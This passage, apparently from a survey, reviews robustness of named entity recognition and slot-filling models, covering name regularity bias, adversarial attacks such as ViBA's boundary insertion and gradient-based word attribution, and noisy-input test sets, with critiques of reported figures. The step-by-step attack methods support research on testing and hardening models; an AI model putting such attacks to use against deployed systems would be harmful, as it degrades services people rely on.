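OntoRock mostly contains unfamiliar names. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) tested familiar-looking names in an unexpected role. Name regularity bias is a model's tendency to give a name its usual type even when the context points to another. *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (2022) illustrates it with the sentence "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture". Obama here is a city in Japan, but a biased model labels it as a person.

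The Name Regularity Bias test (NRB) uses real sentences from Wikipedia, so nobody had to insert a name where it might not fit. Ghaddar and colleagues started from disambiguation pages, which list the different things a term can refer to. They took each name's correct type from Freebase, another public database, and kept only single-word names of people, places and organisations. They then selected sentences in which Stanford CoreNLP, a popular older NER system, gave the name the wrong type with a confidence above 0.85. A context-only tagger also had to label the name correctly, with a gap of at least 0.25 between the probabilities of its top two choices.

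The context-only tagger does not use the name. It puts each possible type in the name's place ("PERSON is located in", "LOCATION is located in") and picks the version that a simple language model, which predicts words from short sequences, rates most likely. This ensures that the nearby words contain a usable clue. A human reviewer removed the 1.3% of sentences that had a wrong label or too little context, which left 5,275. A control set of 5,192 sentences uses the same terms in roles that both taggers labelled correctly, such as Obama the president.

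| Model | CoNLL-trained: CoNLL test / NRB / control | OntoNotes-trained: OntoNotes test / NRB / control |
|---|---|---|
| Flair-LSTM | 93.0 / 27.6 / 99.6 | 89.1 / 33.7 / 94.0 |
| ELMo-LSTM | 92.5 / 31.7 / 98.2 | 89.4 / 34.3 / 94.9 |
| BERT-LSTM | 91.9 / 38.3 / 98.1 | 87.3 / 43.1 / 92.0 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 92.2 / 75.5 / 98.7 | 88.2 / 75.3 / 94.2 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 92.9 / 75.6 / 98.5 | 89.9 / 75.4 / 95.1 |

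The first three models feed the output of a pre-trained language model into a new recurrent network. Their high control scores show that Wikipedia text did not cause the errors. All the models found the name's boundaries in over 99% of cases, so almost all the NRB errors are wrong types. A model that always gave the same type as CoreNLP would score zero, so fine-tuned BERT relied on the context over the name about three times in four.

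Flair and BERT-CRF scored almost the same on OntoRock's new names (59.6 and 59.2), but fine-tuned BERT leads Flair by more than 40 points on NRB when both are trained on OntoNotes. Flair may use context reasonably well when a name is unfamiliar, but not when the context contradicts the type strongly associated with the name. The two tests also used different versions of BERT, since Ghaddar and colleagues used SpanBERT, a variant trained to predict whole missing phrases. BERT's pre-training on Wikipedia may also have helped. Whatever the cause, a model's score on one of these tests is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

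CoreNLP was not among the models tested on NRB, which is an advantage for ranking those models. The sentences are still unusually hard by design, so BERT's score of 75% does not mean that it ignores the context in a quarter of ordinary sentences.

Ghaddar and colleagues credit BERT's pre-training, in which it guesses hidden words from their context. When they fine-tuned a BERT whose weights were random apart from its word vectors, the NRB score fell to the level of the recurrent models. But BERT-LSTM, which uses features from a pre-trained BERT, scores only 38 to 43, so fine-tuning the whole model seems to matter too. Model size and the amount of training data apparently don't matter, since BERT-large did no better than BERT-base, and training on OntoNotes, which is four times larger than CoNLL, didn't help.

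### Making the name less reliable in training

To reduce the bias, Ghaddar and colleagues added noise to names during training. The method applies to names with at least three ordinary words before or after them, so that there is some context to learn from. With probability 0.8, it picks a false type $t'$ for a name of true type $t$ and adds a learned vector to the input vector $x_i$ of each token in the name:

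$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + e_{t \to t'}.$$

Each ordered pair of types has one such vector, so four types need 12. For "New York", the vector $e_{\text{LOC}\to\text{PER}}$ should make the input look like a person's name.

Training minimises two losses. The usual one adjusts the model to predict the true tag, LOC, despite the noise. The other adjusts only the noise vectors and a separate output layer, so that this layer predicts the false tag, PER. The noise thus comes to resemble the false type, and the model has to rely on the surrounding words to predict the true one.

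For BERT-large, the noise alone raised the CoNLL-trained model's NRB score from 75.6 to 86.1, a gain of a little over 10 points rather than the 13 given in the paper's introduction. Two simpler methods also helped. Hiding some of the names in extra training sentences raised the score to 82.9, and freezing the lower half of BERT's layers raised it to 83.1. Together, the three methods raised the score by 14 points to 89.7, and raised the OntoNotes-trained model's score by 13 points to 88.8. Scores on the ordinary test sets barely moved, so they would not help someone choose the less biased model.

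The improvement extended beyond sentences selected like those in NRB. Ghaddar and colleagues also shuffled names across the CoNLL test set regardless of type, so a city's name could replace a person's. BERT-large scored 25.5 on this version, and 38.6 after training with all three methods. The researchers borrowed the idea from *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (2020), but they consider such tests flawed because the name is sometimes the only clue to its type. In "James won the league", the subject could be a player or a team, so a model that labels the new name by its usual type may be right.

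Adding solved examples to the input was less successful. *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning* found that this consistently raised scores on the control set but raised NRB scores less, or lowered them, so the examples may have strengthened the bias.

### Large language models and other tasks

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open large language models for NER and concluded that they do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels. Replacing labels such as LOC with arbitrary letters changed average F1 by less than 0.2 points. But the names stayed the same, and the models saw the new letters during fine-tuning. A model that had memorised "Oslo" as a location could learn to label it C instead, so the result does not answer the question that OntoRock tests. The models also did poorly when shown only five examples and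 not fine-tuned, which is better evidence that they had not memorised the dataset's answers in pre-training.

Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, varied the names. They put over 12,000 real personal names into two-sentence texts, each name one letter different from a term for something else, such as "Italys" from "Italy". GPT-5 found 72% of these names and GPT-5-mini found 86%, while both found at least 97% of common American first names. Flair, an older tagger, found 83%, a higher share than nine of the twelve language models found. These language models are now more than a year old, and newer generations generally found more of the names.

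Pham and colleagues wrote the texts to suit both a person and the thing the name resembles, so the context often can't show which is meant, whereas in NRB it can. When they gave volunteers some of the names that models often missed, the volunteers recognised only 66% as people. Some of the models' misses therefore reflect real ambiguity, but a name missed for that reason is still exposed in a document meant to be anonymised.

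Over-reliance on names also occurs outside token-level tasks. In relation extraction, a model reads a sentence with two marked names and labels how they are related, such as employer and employee. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023) found that replacing the names cut F1 by 30% to 50%, about the same relative drop as new names caused for the six systems on OntoRock. New names should affect the answer even less here than in NER, because the context should decide the relation. *What's in a Name?* (2020) found that models for inference and for working out which words refer to the same person were also sensitive to new names, while a question-answering model that picks its answer out of a passage was completely robust to them.

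## Attacks built for label sequences and span boundaries

Lin et al. and Dirkson et al. choose edits that should leave the old labels correct, such as swapping a name for another of its class. Other researchers start from the tagger's output and look for changes that the tagger handles badly. Han et al. rewrite the whole sentence and take the new labels from other models. Yang et al. insert a single token, copied from a name in the same sentence. Chen et al. change the context words that should help most in labelling a name. *Adversarial Robustness for Large Language NER models using Disentanglement and Word Attributions* (Jin, Vinzamuri et al., 2023) uses the model's gradients to choose which context words and names to change.

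| Attack | What it changes | What counts as success | Correct labels after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence rewriting | the whole sentence | the output differs from that of two reference models | supplied by the reference models |
| Boundary insertion | one inserted token | a prediction changes, whether or not it was right before | not used |
| Context words | up to five words outside the names | no success rate, only the fall in F1 | the old ones |
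| Word attribution | up to three words, names included | the model mislabels at least one name in the sentence | the old ones |

### Rewriting the sentence and consulting two other taggers

An edit that turns "I am a writer" into "I fire a writer" changes the correct parse. To supply the new answer, Han and colleagues use two reference models, B and C, which do the same task as the victim A. If B and C agree with each other but not with A, then A is probably wrong. The score for a rewritten sentence $\hat{x}$ is

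$$s_p(\hat{x}) = f(B,C) - f(A,B) - f(A,C),$$

where $f$ is the agreement between two outputs. (The paper calls $f$ a difference, but the signs make sense only if it measures agreement.) Suppose $f$ is the share of words that get the same tag. If all three taggers agree on a five-word sentence, the score is $1-1-1=-1$. If B and C agree on every word and A differs from them on two, it is $1-0.6-0.6=-0.2$.

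A recurrent network rewrites the sentences. It first learns to reconstruct sentences from damaged versions, so that its output stays close to its input. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for a weighted sum of the score above, fluency as measured by GPT-2, and similarity of meaning to the original. The network needs the victim's output only during this reinforcement learning. Afterwards it rewrites each new sentence in one pass, whereas TextFooler has to query the victim for every text.

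The attacked part-of-speech tagger was a recurrent network from 2016 with a CRF layer. The reference taggers were the Stanford tagger and Senna, which are older and probably slightly less accurate. The baseline attack used gradients to replace words in a single step. People also checked samples of 50 altered sentences.

| Text | Words wrong: references / people | Sentences with an error: references / people |
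|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.2% / – | 45.7% / – |
| Single-step replacement | 6.5% / 1.8% | 71.6% / 16% |
| Rewritten by the generator | 14.5% / 8.1% | 89.0% / 52% |

The tagger mislabels 2.45% of words on the ordinary test set. Against that baseline, the single-step attack did no visible damage by human judgment, even though the automatically measured error rate doubled. The generator more than tripled the ordinary error rate by human judgment, but the automatic figures still overstate its success considerably.

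One reason may be how the automatic figures combine the references. Han and colleagues say that they discarded sentences on which the references disagreed. On unaltered text, the victim differed from one reference in 30.6% of sentences and from the other in 35.5%, an average of 33%. When the references disagree, the victim must differ from at least one of them, so its average rate on the discarded sentences is at least 50%, and removing them cannot raise the overall average from 33% to 45.7%. The numbers fit better if a sentence counted as wrong whenever the victim differed from either reference, which would also count the references' mistakes as the victim's. The parser's figures on unaltered text have the same problem.

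The attack also works better when the reference parsers differ in design from the victim and from each other. In the parsing experiment, people found errors in 18.3% of words when all three parsers had different designs. The figure was 13.6% when the two references shared a design that differed from the victim's. It fell to 11.4% when both references had the victim's design, because references that make the same mistakes as the victim cannot reveal them.

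Since the references supply new labels, the rewritten sentence doesn't have to keep its old ones, and it can differ greatly from the original. "Market crumbled." became "The market went.", and the tagger labelled "The" as a proper noun. That is certainly an error, though a very odd one for a tagger with 97.55% accuracy. The rewritten sentences were slightly more predictable than the originals under GPT-2, while people rated their fluency at 3.88 out of 5. Volunteers in the parsing experiment rated original sentences at 4.64.

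Retraining on the generated examples raised the tagger's accuracy from 97.55% to 97.68%. After similar retraining, the parser's error rate, as judged by people, fell by 1.3 percentage points for words and 2 points for sentences. The 2-point drop is only one sentence out of 50, so the reported p-value of less than $10^{-20}$ cannot be right.

### Inserting one end of a name somewhere else

Unlike a sentence classifier, a tagger has to find the first and last token of every name. Yang and colleagues suspected that taggers rely too heavily on these boundary tokens. In one of their examples, the model correctly tags "Paul Fischer" as a person but fails to recognise the full name after they insert a second "Fischer" at the start of the sentence.

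Their attack, ViBA (Virtual Boundary Attack), automates this:

1. Run the victim on the sentence and note the names it finds.
2. Treat each of those names, and the two tokens on either side, as a safety zone.
3. Copy the first or last token of a name and insert it somewhere outside the safety zones.
4. Run the victim again. Ignore the inserted token and its two neighbours on either side. If any other prediction has changed, the attack has succeeded. Call this the spillover test.
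5. Otherwise, hide the original name behind a mask and run the victim once more. If the label on the inserted token changes, the attack has also succeeded. Call this the masking test.
6. If neither test succeeds, try the next position or token.

The table gives the share of sentences on which ViBA succeeded. MSRA is a Chinese news dataset. The last two columns show other attacks on RoBERTa-large. Yang and colleagues adapted these attacks so that any change in the predicted tags counted as a success.

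| Test set | Most insertions to try | ViBA on BERT-base | ViBA on RoBERTa-large | RockNER | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-NUT 2017 | 62 | 57.1% | 67.1% | 64.3% | 55.5% |
| OntoNotes, English | 118 | 73.2% | 70.0% | 17.1% | 55.0% |
| MSRA | 247 | 91.2% | 91.7% | 53.6% | 56.4% |
| OntoNotes, Chinese | 282 | 85.5% | 86.9% | 72.2% | 40.7% |

The second column gives a rough upper limit on the number of attempts for an average sentence, calculated as two boundary tokens per name times the number of names times the number of positions. Much of the gap between English and Chinese could come from the larger number of attempts in Chinese, and Yang and colleagues also point to the smaller search space in English. Newer or larger models did not help much. The attack succeeded on 70.7% of the English OntoNotes sentences with DeBERTa-large, and on 93.2% of the MSRA sentences with MacBERT-large,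 a Chinese model.

ViBA always makes one edit, while RockNER averages about two and CLARE between 1.2 and 5.9. ViBA is also fast, because the number of attempts grows only with the number of names times the sentence length. It processed sentences more than 90 times as fast as CLARE, and 30% to 60% faster than RockNER on every dataset except W-NUT, where its lead over RockNER was larger.

RockNER's 17.1% on English OntoNotes is suspiciously low. In Lin and colleagues' own test, RoBERTa-CRF mislabelled 37% of the replaced names, and most sentences with names have more than one. The adapted version averaged only 2.1 edits per sentence, which suggests that it left many names unchanged, so ViBA's lead on this dataset is probably exaggerated.

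### Are ViBA's successes errors?

Neither test uses the correct labels, so the spillover test counts an insertion as a successful attack even if it makes the model correct an earlier mistake. But when a word several positions away makes the model drop a confident, correct label, as with "Paul Fischer", the change is hard to call anything but an error.

The masking test is much less convincing, because some of the label changes it reveals are sensible uses of context, and the test provides no way to distinguish these from mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' example, the model tags an inserted "South" as a place while "South Korea" is in the sentence, and stops doing so once that name is hidden. They consider this pathological, but a reader who sees a stray "Fischer" also uses a nearby "Paul Fischer" to work out that it is a surname.

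This affects a large part of the English results. For RoBERTa-large on OntoNotes, 17.1% of names triggered the spillover test and 52.6% triggered the masking test. With 2.45 names per sentence, the spillover test can account for at most $2.45 \times 17.1 \approx 42$ of the 70 successes per hundred sentences, so at least 28 came from the masking test alone. DeBERTa had the lowest spillover rate, 14.5% of names, but a slightly higher overall success rate than RoBERTa. Spillover rates were much higher on W-NUT, from 41% to 55%.

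ViBA's safety zones make changes to the correct labels less likely but do not rule them out, although Yang and colleagues write that their design avoids such changes perfectly. The zones surround only the names that the model found, so ViBA can insert a word into the middle of a name that the model missed. This is most likely on W-NUT, whose unusual names are hard to find. The zones are also narrower in Chinese, where a token is usually one character and two characters often make up a single word.

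It is harder to decide how the inserted token itself should be labelled. A surname on its own may still refer to a person, while a stray "South" may refer to nothing. ViBA doesn't need the correct label during the attack, because it either ignores the inserted token's label or compares two predictions of it. Retraining requires a label, and Yang and colleagues used O for every inserted token. On English OntoNotes, retraining this way lowered the attack's success rate from 73.2% to 68.6% but also cut ordinary F1 from 89.2 to 75.4. They describe the harm to F1 as not substantial, which is true only of the Chinese data, where it fell from 85.0 to 84.1. Teaching the model that "Fischer" is not part of a name is a plausible cause of the English loss.

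Hiding boundary tokens at random during fine-tuning worked better. Hiding them with a probability of 0.3 cut the attack's success rate on English OntoNotes to 63.7% and lowered F1 by 0.4 points. On the Chinese version, the same setting raised the success rate from 85.5% to 87.1%.

Boundaries may not be the underlying weakness. Yang and colleagues found that hiding a boundary token lowered the model's confidence in a name's type far more than hiding an inner token did, and more than five times as much on MSRA. But only names of three or more tokens have an inner token, while hiding the only token of a one-token name removes the whole name. Unless they compared names of the same length, the result partly reflects how much of the name was left. They also report no control attack that inserts an inner token or an unrelated name, so they don't show whether boundary tokens are especially harmful.

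### Choosing the words that give a name its type

Chen and colleagues leave the names alone and test five ways of choosing context words:

- at random;
- by part of speech, taking nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as RockNER does;
- by grammatical dependency, taking words linked to a name in the sentence's parse;
- by chunk, taking words in noun phrases near a name;
- by gradient, taking words whose interaction with the name most affects BERT's output.

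The attacks replace each chosen word with either a random synonym from WordNet, a dictionary of related words, or a word predicted by RoBERTa. They don't test substitutes against the victim model, so the results are closer to those from a fixed perturbed test set than to those from TextFooler's search. Only the gradient method uses the victim model to choose which words to replace.

The attacks targeted BERT-base with a linear output layer, using CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes 5.0 and W-NUT 2017. Changing five words lowered F1 by 10 to 20 points, and the losses were generally largest when the words were chosen by the gradient method or at random. Choosing words by dependency worked well when only a few were changed but did relatively worse as the number grew, and choosing by part of speech was usually the weakest method. Substitutes from RoBERTa lowered F1 much more than synonyms did, but left the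 sentences slightly less similar to the originals.

Chen and colleagues conclude that their methods beat strong baselines, but random choice, the simplest baseline, did as much damage as their best method. The gradient method's advantage is that it kept the text more similar to the original. Replacing five words is also a large change, about a fifth of the text, because English OntoNotes sentences that contain a name average 24 tokens.

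The attack looks for the words that determine a name's type, which are also the words most likely to change the correct label when replaced. Chen and colleagues rely on synonyms and RoBERTa's predictions to prevent this. In their "Wilson" example, replacing "rackets" with a synonym would probably keep the company label correct. But RoBERTa predicts words that fit the gap, so it might produce "guidance", which could make that label wrong, or a new name, which would be wrongly labelled O. Some of the extra damage from RoBERTa's substitutes could therefore come from wrong labels, and Chen and colleagues report no human check that would settle this.

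### Word attribution, with names included

Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues rank words with integrated gradients. The method moves the input gradually from a blank vector $x'$ to the real one $x$ and adds up how strongly the model's output $F$ responds along the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

On CoNLL, 98.9% of the words ranked as most important were context words, although these make up only 83.2% of the text. To correct this, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues train a network to rebuild each name's vector without the information about its context, which they call disentanglement. Ranking with the rebuilt vectors lowered the share of context words to 81.3%.

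The attack then replaces the top one to three words, taking new names from Wikidata and new context words from a language model. It tests at most ten of the resulting sentences, prioritizing those most similar to the original.

The table shows the F1 of a BERT model with a CRF layer under different ways of choosing the words.

| Word choice | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98% | 90% |
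| Random | 87% | 61% |
| Integrated gradients alone | 86% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients with disentanglement | 82% | 51% |

Without disentanglement, the gradients were barely better than chance on CoNLL and worse than chance on OntoNotes, probably because they selected hardly any names. In a separate test on OntoNotes, replacing names did far more damage than replacing context words, so the model probably did not rely on context as heavily as the gradients suggested. The disentangled ranking did 5 to 10 points more damage than random choice, even though both pick names about equally often. The gradients therefore seem useful for choosing among names or among context words, but not for comparing names with context words.

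RockNER matched the attack's 54% success rate on CoNLL but changed 35% of the words, compared with 22% for the attack. The comparison on OntoNotes is weaker. For the separate tests of context and names, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues compared their results with scores identical to those Lin and colleagues had published for their own BERT-CRF. Lin and colleagues' context words were aimed at BLSTM-CRF, so it is not surprising that an attack aimed at BERT itself caused a larger drop.

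The attack also worked on two generative models, though both are now old. Replacing one word cut the F1 of a T5 model fine-tuned to follow NER instructions from 47.2% to 38.0%. The attack fooled Llama 2 on 25.6% of CoNLL sentences, compared with 18.2% for a randomly chosen word.

Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues judge their examples partly by similarity of meaning. They class one edit as improper because it changes "against Manchester United" to "for Manchester United", but the edit is a fair test because every name keeps its type. Two examples they present as successes are more doubtful, because the model's label may be correct. In one, the model labels "China News" in "my China News program" as a work of art instead of an organisation, but OntoNotes labels programmes as works of art. In the other, it labels "Berlin Municipality" as an organisation instead of a geopolitical entity, in a sentence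 about the municipality's departments.

### Would a different output layer help?

A CRF layer discourages illegal tag sequences, while span-based models don't use tags. One such model, SpanNER, considers every possible span of text and estimates how likely it is to be each type of entity, according to *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026).

None of the four attack papers compares the same encoder with and without a CRF, or with a span-based output. Han and colleagues' tagger and Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues' BERT both had CRF layers and were still vulnerable. Chen and colleagues' BERT had no CRF layer, but the attacks differ too much for a comparison across papers to isolate the CRF's effect.

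Yang and colleagues come closest to addressing the question, because they attribute ViBA's success to the output layer. When they hid the original name, the encoder's vector for the inserted token changed little (cosine similarity above 0.93), but the token's label often changed. This is weak evidence that the output layer is responsible, because a small overall change in a 768-dimensional vector can still be large in the few directions that determine the label.

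A CRF would not obviously prevent the errors that these attacks cause most clearly. The label sequence is still legal if a model tags both words of "Paul Fischer" as O or gives the whole name the wrong type. A CRF should help more when an attack breaks a name into illegal fragments. A span-based model cannot produce such fragments, but one that depends heavily on the first and last tokens of each span could be more vulnerable to a stray boundary token.

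## Fixed test suites across models and languages: TextFlint and noisy slot filling

Most attacks built for label sequences use the victim model to choose their edits. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a toolkit that instead produces fixed test suites for 12 language tasks, several of them token-level. It has 20 general edits and 60 task-specific ones, and the researchers used it to turn 24 standard datasets into 6,903 altered versions. None of these edits needs to query the model being tested, though some use other models, for instance to suggest replacement words.

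| Kind of test | Example |
|---|---|
| General edit | A slip on the keyboard turns "word" into "worf" |
| Edit for NER | "USTC" becomes "University of Science and Technology of China" |
| Edit for part-of-speech tagging | "apple" becomes "imponderable", which can be a noun or an adjective |
| Edit for Chinese word segmentation | "I waved at Xiao Ming" becomes "I waved at Xiang Ming", where the new name's first character and the character before it can also spell "towards" |
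| Subpopulation | Score only the shortest or the longest fifth of the test sentences |

Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so a segmentation model has to find the boundaries, often by labelling each character with its position in a word. A subpopulation is a slice of the original test set. The text is unchanged, so the original labels still apply. Gui and colleagues report subpopulation scores only for natural language inference, where eight models averaged 88.1% on the shortest fifth and 85.3% on the longest.

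### TextFlint's scores for token-level tasks

For NER, Gui and colleagues altered the CoNLL-2003 test set in five ways. They joined sentences, misspelled names ("Shenghai" for "Shanghai"), spelled out acronyms, and replaced names either with ones outside the models' vocabulary or with ones from another category. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Original | Sentences joined | Names misspelled | Acronyms spelled out | Unseen names | Names from another category |
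|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-CRF | 88.5 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 54.5 | 43.6 | 41.3 |
| CNN-LSTM-CRF | 90.6 | 88.0 | 79.1 | 61.2 | 59.0 | 44.2 |
| LM-LSTM-CRF | 90.9 | 88.2 | 82.9 | 65.4 | 70.4 | 44.3 |
| TENER | 91.4 | 90.3 | 82.3 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 45.4 |
| GRN | 91.6 | 89.3 | 82.7 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 42.9 |
| ELMo | 91.8 | 90.7 | 86.2 | 61.8 | 68.1 | 44.1 |
| Pooled Flair | 91.9 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 67.9 | 71.7 | 43.6 |
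| Flair | 92.2 | 90.7 | 86.8 | 66.1 | 73.5 | 45.3 |
| BERT-base, uncased | 90.4 | 90.1 | 81.3 | 78.3 | 64.5 | 47.2 |
| BERT-base, cased | 91.4 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 79.3 | 68.7 | 44.4 |

(The original scores for the misspelling test are 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than those shown.)

The best model depends on how the text is edited. Spelling out acronyms lowered the scores of the two BERT models by 12 points and those of the other models by 24 to 40. Flair did better than BERT on unseen names, possibly because it processes text character by character.

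The last column looks wrong, because ten quite different models all score between 41 and 47, although their scores on unseen names are spread over 30 points. Gui and colleagues illustrate this edit by changing "I love NLP" to "I love Shanghai", but don't state which label the new name should have. If it keeps the old word's label, a model that correctly tags "Shanghai" as a location is marked wrong, and good models would all score badly, much as they do here. This column is also the only NER result that supports the paper's claim that BERT's performance fell by more than 50%, and it does so only for the cased version.

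Native speakers rated the plausibility and grammar of the altered sentences, but these ratings would not have caught the problem, because a sentence like "I love Shanghai" is plausible and grammatical whatever its label. The category swap barely changed the plausibility score (3.48 before, 3.44 after). Joining sentences lowered plausibility far more, from 4.14 to 3.54, but hardly affected the models.

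Gui and colleagues also combined unseen names with common spelling errors. On average across the ten models, the combination lowered scores by 32 points, less than the 40-point sum of the separate losses. The paper reports that the combination can do more damage than that sum, citing TENER's loss of 45.6 points to the combination but only 20.2 and 11.0 to the separate edits. However, the 20.2 is Pooled Flair's loss, apparently because some rows got mixed up. TENER lost 35.7 points to unseen names, so its combined loss was also slightly smaller than the sum.

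For Chinese word segmentation, each cell gives F1 before and after the edit. The first two systems match the text against a dictionary, forwards or backwards.

| Model | New surname | New number | Verb repeated | Abbreviation spelled out | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward matching | 82.1 → 78.4 | 83.6 → 79.9 | 82.0 → 78.1 | 84.3 → 79.1 | 84.0 → 79.3 |
| Backward matching | 83.2 → 79.3 | 83.9 → 80.1 | 82.5 → 78.6 | 84.8 → 79.5 | 84.4 → 79.8 |
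| CRF | 93.8 → 91.7 | 93.3 → 89.3 | 91.1 → 87.3 | 94.2 → 87.8 | 93.5 → 92.0 |
| CWS-LSTM | 94.9 → 91.6 | 95.3 → 91.3 | 93.2 → 88.9 | 95.5 → 88.9 | 94.8 → 93.0 |
| CWS | 95.0 → 91.3 | 94.1 → 86.4 | 92.4 → 87.9 | 94.9 → 91.0 | 94.0 → 92.9 |
| GreedyCWS | 95.2 → 91.7 | 94.0 → 86.8 | 93.3 → 88.5 | 94.8 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 93.1 |
| Sub-CWS | 95.7 → 92.9 | 96.9 → 92.3 | 94.0 → 89.3 | 96.5 → 89.5 | 96.2 → 94.8 |
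| MCCWS | 92.3 → 90.0 | 92.9 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 85.8 | 93.1 → 87.0 | 92.4 → 89.8 |

These losses are much smaller than those for NER, but segmentation F1 counts every word in the sentence, and most words stay the same, while NER F1 counts only the names, which most of the NER edits change. The dictionary systems lose about as much as the trained ones, except on synonyms, where they lose more. They aren't trained and so can't have learned shortcuts, which suggests that much of the difficulty probably comes from the ambiguous and unfamiliar words themselves.

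Gui and colleagues give no table of scores for part-of-speech tagging, but they report that putting the whole text in capitals significantly hurt almost every tagger.

### Slot filling with noise written by people

Slot filling labels the words in a request that give its details, such as a date, a city or a price. In "can we go ahead and get the cheap one please", "cheap" gets the tag B-price and every other word gets O. A booking system acts on these details, and the requests it receives often contain typing or speech-recognition errors.

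*Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Noise-SF, a test set built from requests about hotels, restaurants, trains and tourist attractions. Crowdworkers for an earlier dialogue benchmark, RADDLE, had written noisy versions of these requests, and five graduate students labelled them. Each of the 861 clean requests has five noisy versions. Liu and colleagues tested two models trained only on clean text. Both use a recurrent network and a CRF layer, but one starts from fixed word vectors and the other from BERT-large.

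| Noise | Example | Slot values altered | F1, word vectors | F1, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "...get the cheap one please" | – | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| Typos | "...get teh cheep one ?" | 38.5% | 64.3 | 67.6 |
| Speech errors | "...get the chief one please" | 27.9% | 82.1 | 82.8 |
| Verbosity | a long sentence ending "on the cheap end" | 17.8% | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Simplification | "cheap one" | 21.3% | 85.9 | 87.7 |
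| Paraphrase | "i want to proceed with the inexpensive place" | 19.7% | 88.1 | 90.4 |

The two kinds of noise that most often altered the slot values also reduced performance the most. BERT added surprisingly little on noisy text, between 0.7 and 3.3 points.

Human annotators could update labels in ways an automatic tool would struggle to match. When a speech error turned "indian food" into "in d and food", they tagged the first three words B-food, I-food, I-food. When a wordy version of a request for one ticket left out the number, they removed the slot. But some labels are very hard to recover from the text. For example, "chief" is still labeled as a price because the speaker meant "cheap", so part of the drop in F1 comes from missing information rather than a weakness of the model.

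Liu and colleagues call the noise real but acknowledge that crowdsourced errors may differ from those of actual users. Real noisy requests come without a clean version, so a before-and-after comparison is almost impossible. The typos are dense, as in "yus i wod lik a tiket for onee". More ordinary misspellings seem to do less harm. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, took misspellings in six languages from Wikipedia's edit history and found average losses of 2.3 to 4.3 points across nine models. Those averages combine NER with two sentence-level tasks, inference and intent classification (deciding what a request is for).

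Adding random letter changes to the training data raised the BERT model's F1 on typos from 67.6 to 78.0, but slightly lowered it on paraphrased, wordy and simplified requests. Training on a broader mix of noise may work better. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, trained BERT-based models to handle several of seven noise types at once. On average, this raised slot-labelling F1 by 15 points and intent accuracy by 10.8%, so the token-level task seems to have had more lost performance to recover, although the two metrics aren't on the same scale.

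Liu and colleagues also used TextFlint to alter SNIPS, another slot-filling dataset. The word-vector model's F1 fell from 93.9 to 55.7 with typos, 80.8 with synonyms, 71.2 with irrelevant text added, and 33.0 with all three. The irrelevant text changed no slot values but lowered F1, probably because the model labeled parts of it as slot values. *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022) reports the same type of error in other languages. On noisy requests, the multilingual model XLM-R marked irrelevant words as slot values 315 times in German, 358 in Spanish, 413 in French and 671 in Hindi.

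### Prompted language models on the same kinds of noise

*Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares specialised slot-filling models with two prompted OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. The test set, Noise-LLM, also comes from RADDLE and has the same five kinds of noise as Noise-SF. A correct answer gives each slot value's boundaries and type, and the researchers scored ChatGPT's answers by hand. They also tried adding ten examples to ChatGPT's prompt, either whole labelled sentences or single slot values with their types. PSSAT, the better of two models trained to handle noise, represents the specialised models here.

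| Model | Clean | Typos | Speech errors | Paraphrase | Simplification | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSSAT | 96.4 | 68.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 89.7 | 85.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 43.1 | 34.3 | 39.3 | 38.4 | 40.1 | 37.2 |
| ChatGPT | 71.4 | 40.7 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 65.5 | 55.6 |
| ChatGPT, example sentences | 68.2 | 65.0 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 73.0 | 61.8 |
| ChatGPT, example slot values | 74.1 | 62.2 | 55.4 | 75.6 | 71.0 | 71.8 |

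PSSAT led in every column, but the smaller differences are unreliable. Noise-LLM has only 30 requests of each kind, and Dong and colleagues don't say whether they scored PSSAT on the same 30. ChatGPT's score on clean text ranged from 54 to 78 depending on how they chose the examples. They reported the selection methods that did best on the noisy test data, which inflates the scores in the last two rows. With example sentences, ChatGPT did better on speech errors than on clean text, most likely by chance.

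Four more tests combined types of noise in SNIPS requests. ChatGPT scored 59.7 on clean requests and between 26 and 31 on the mixtures, below its score on any single type. Dong and colleagues didn't test the specialised models on the mixtures. Both OpenAI models are now several generations old, so the figures don't show what current models can do.

### Entity recognition in English, German, Hindi and Polish

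Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, looked for edits that work in any language. They shuffled names of the same type across the test set, or replaced the names of people and places with fake ones from a program called Faker. To change the context, they masked up to three words outside the names in each sentence and had a language model fill the gaps. The table gives F1 for a fine-tuned English model from the T-NER library and for multilingual BERT in German and Hindi. The "mixed" datasets, from the MultiCoNER collection, combine Wikipedia sentences, questions and search queries.

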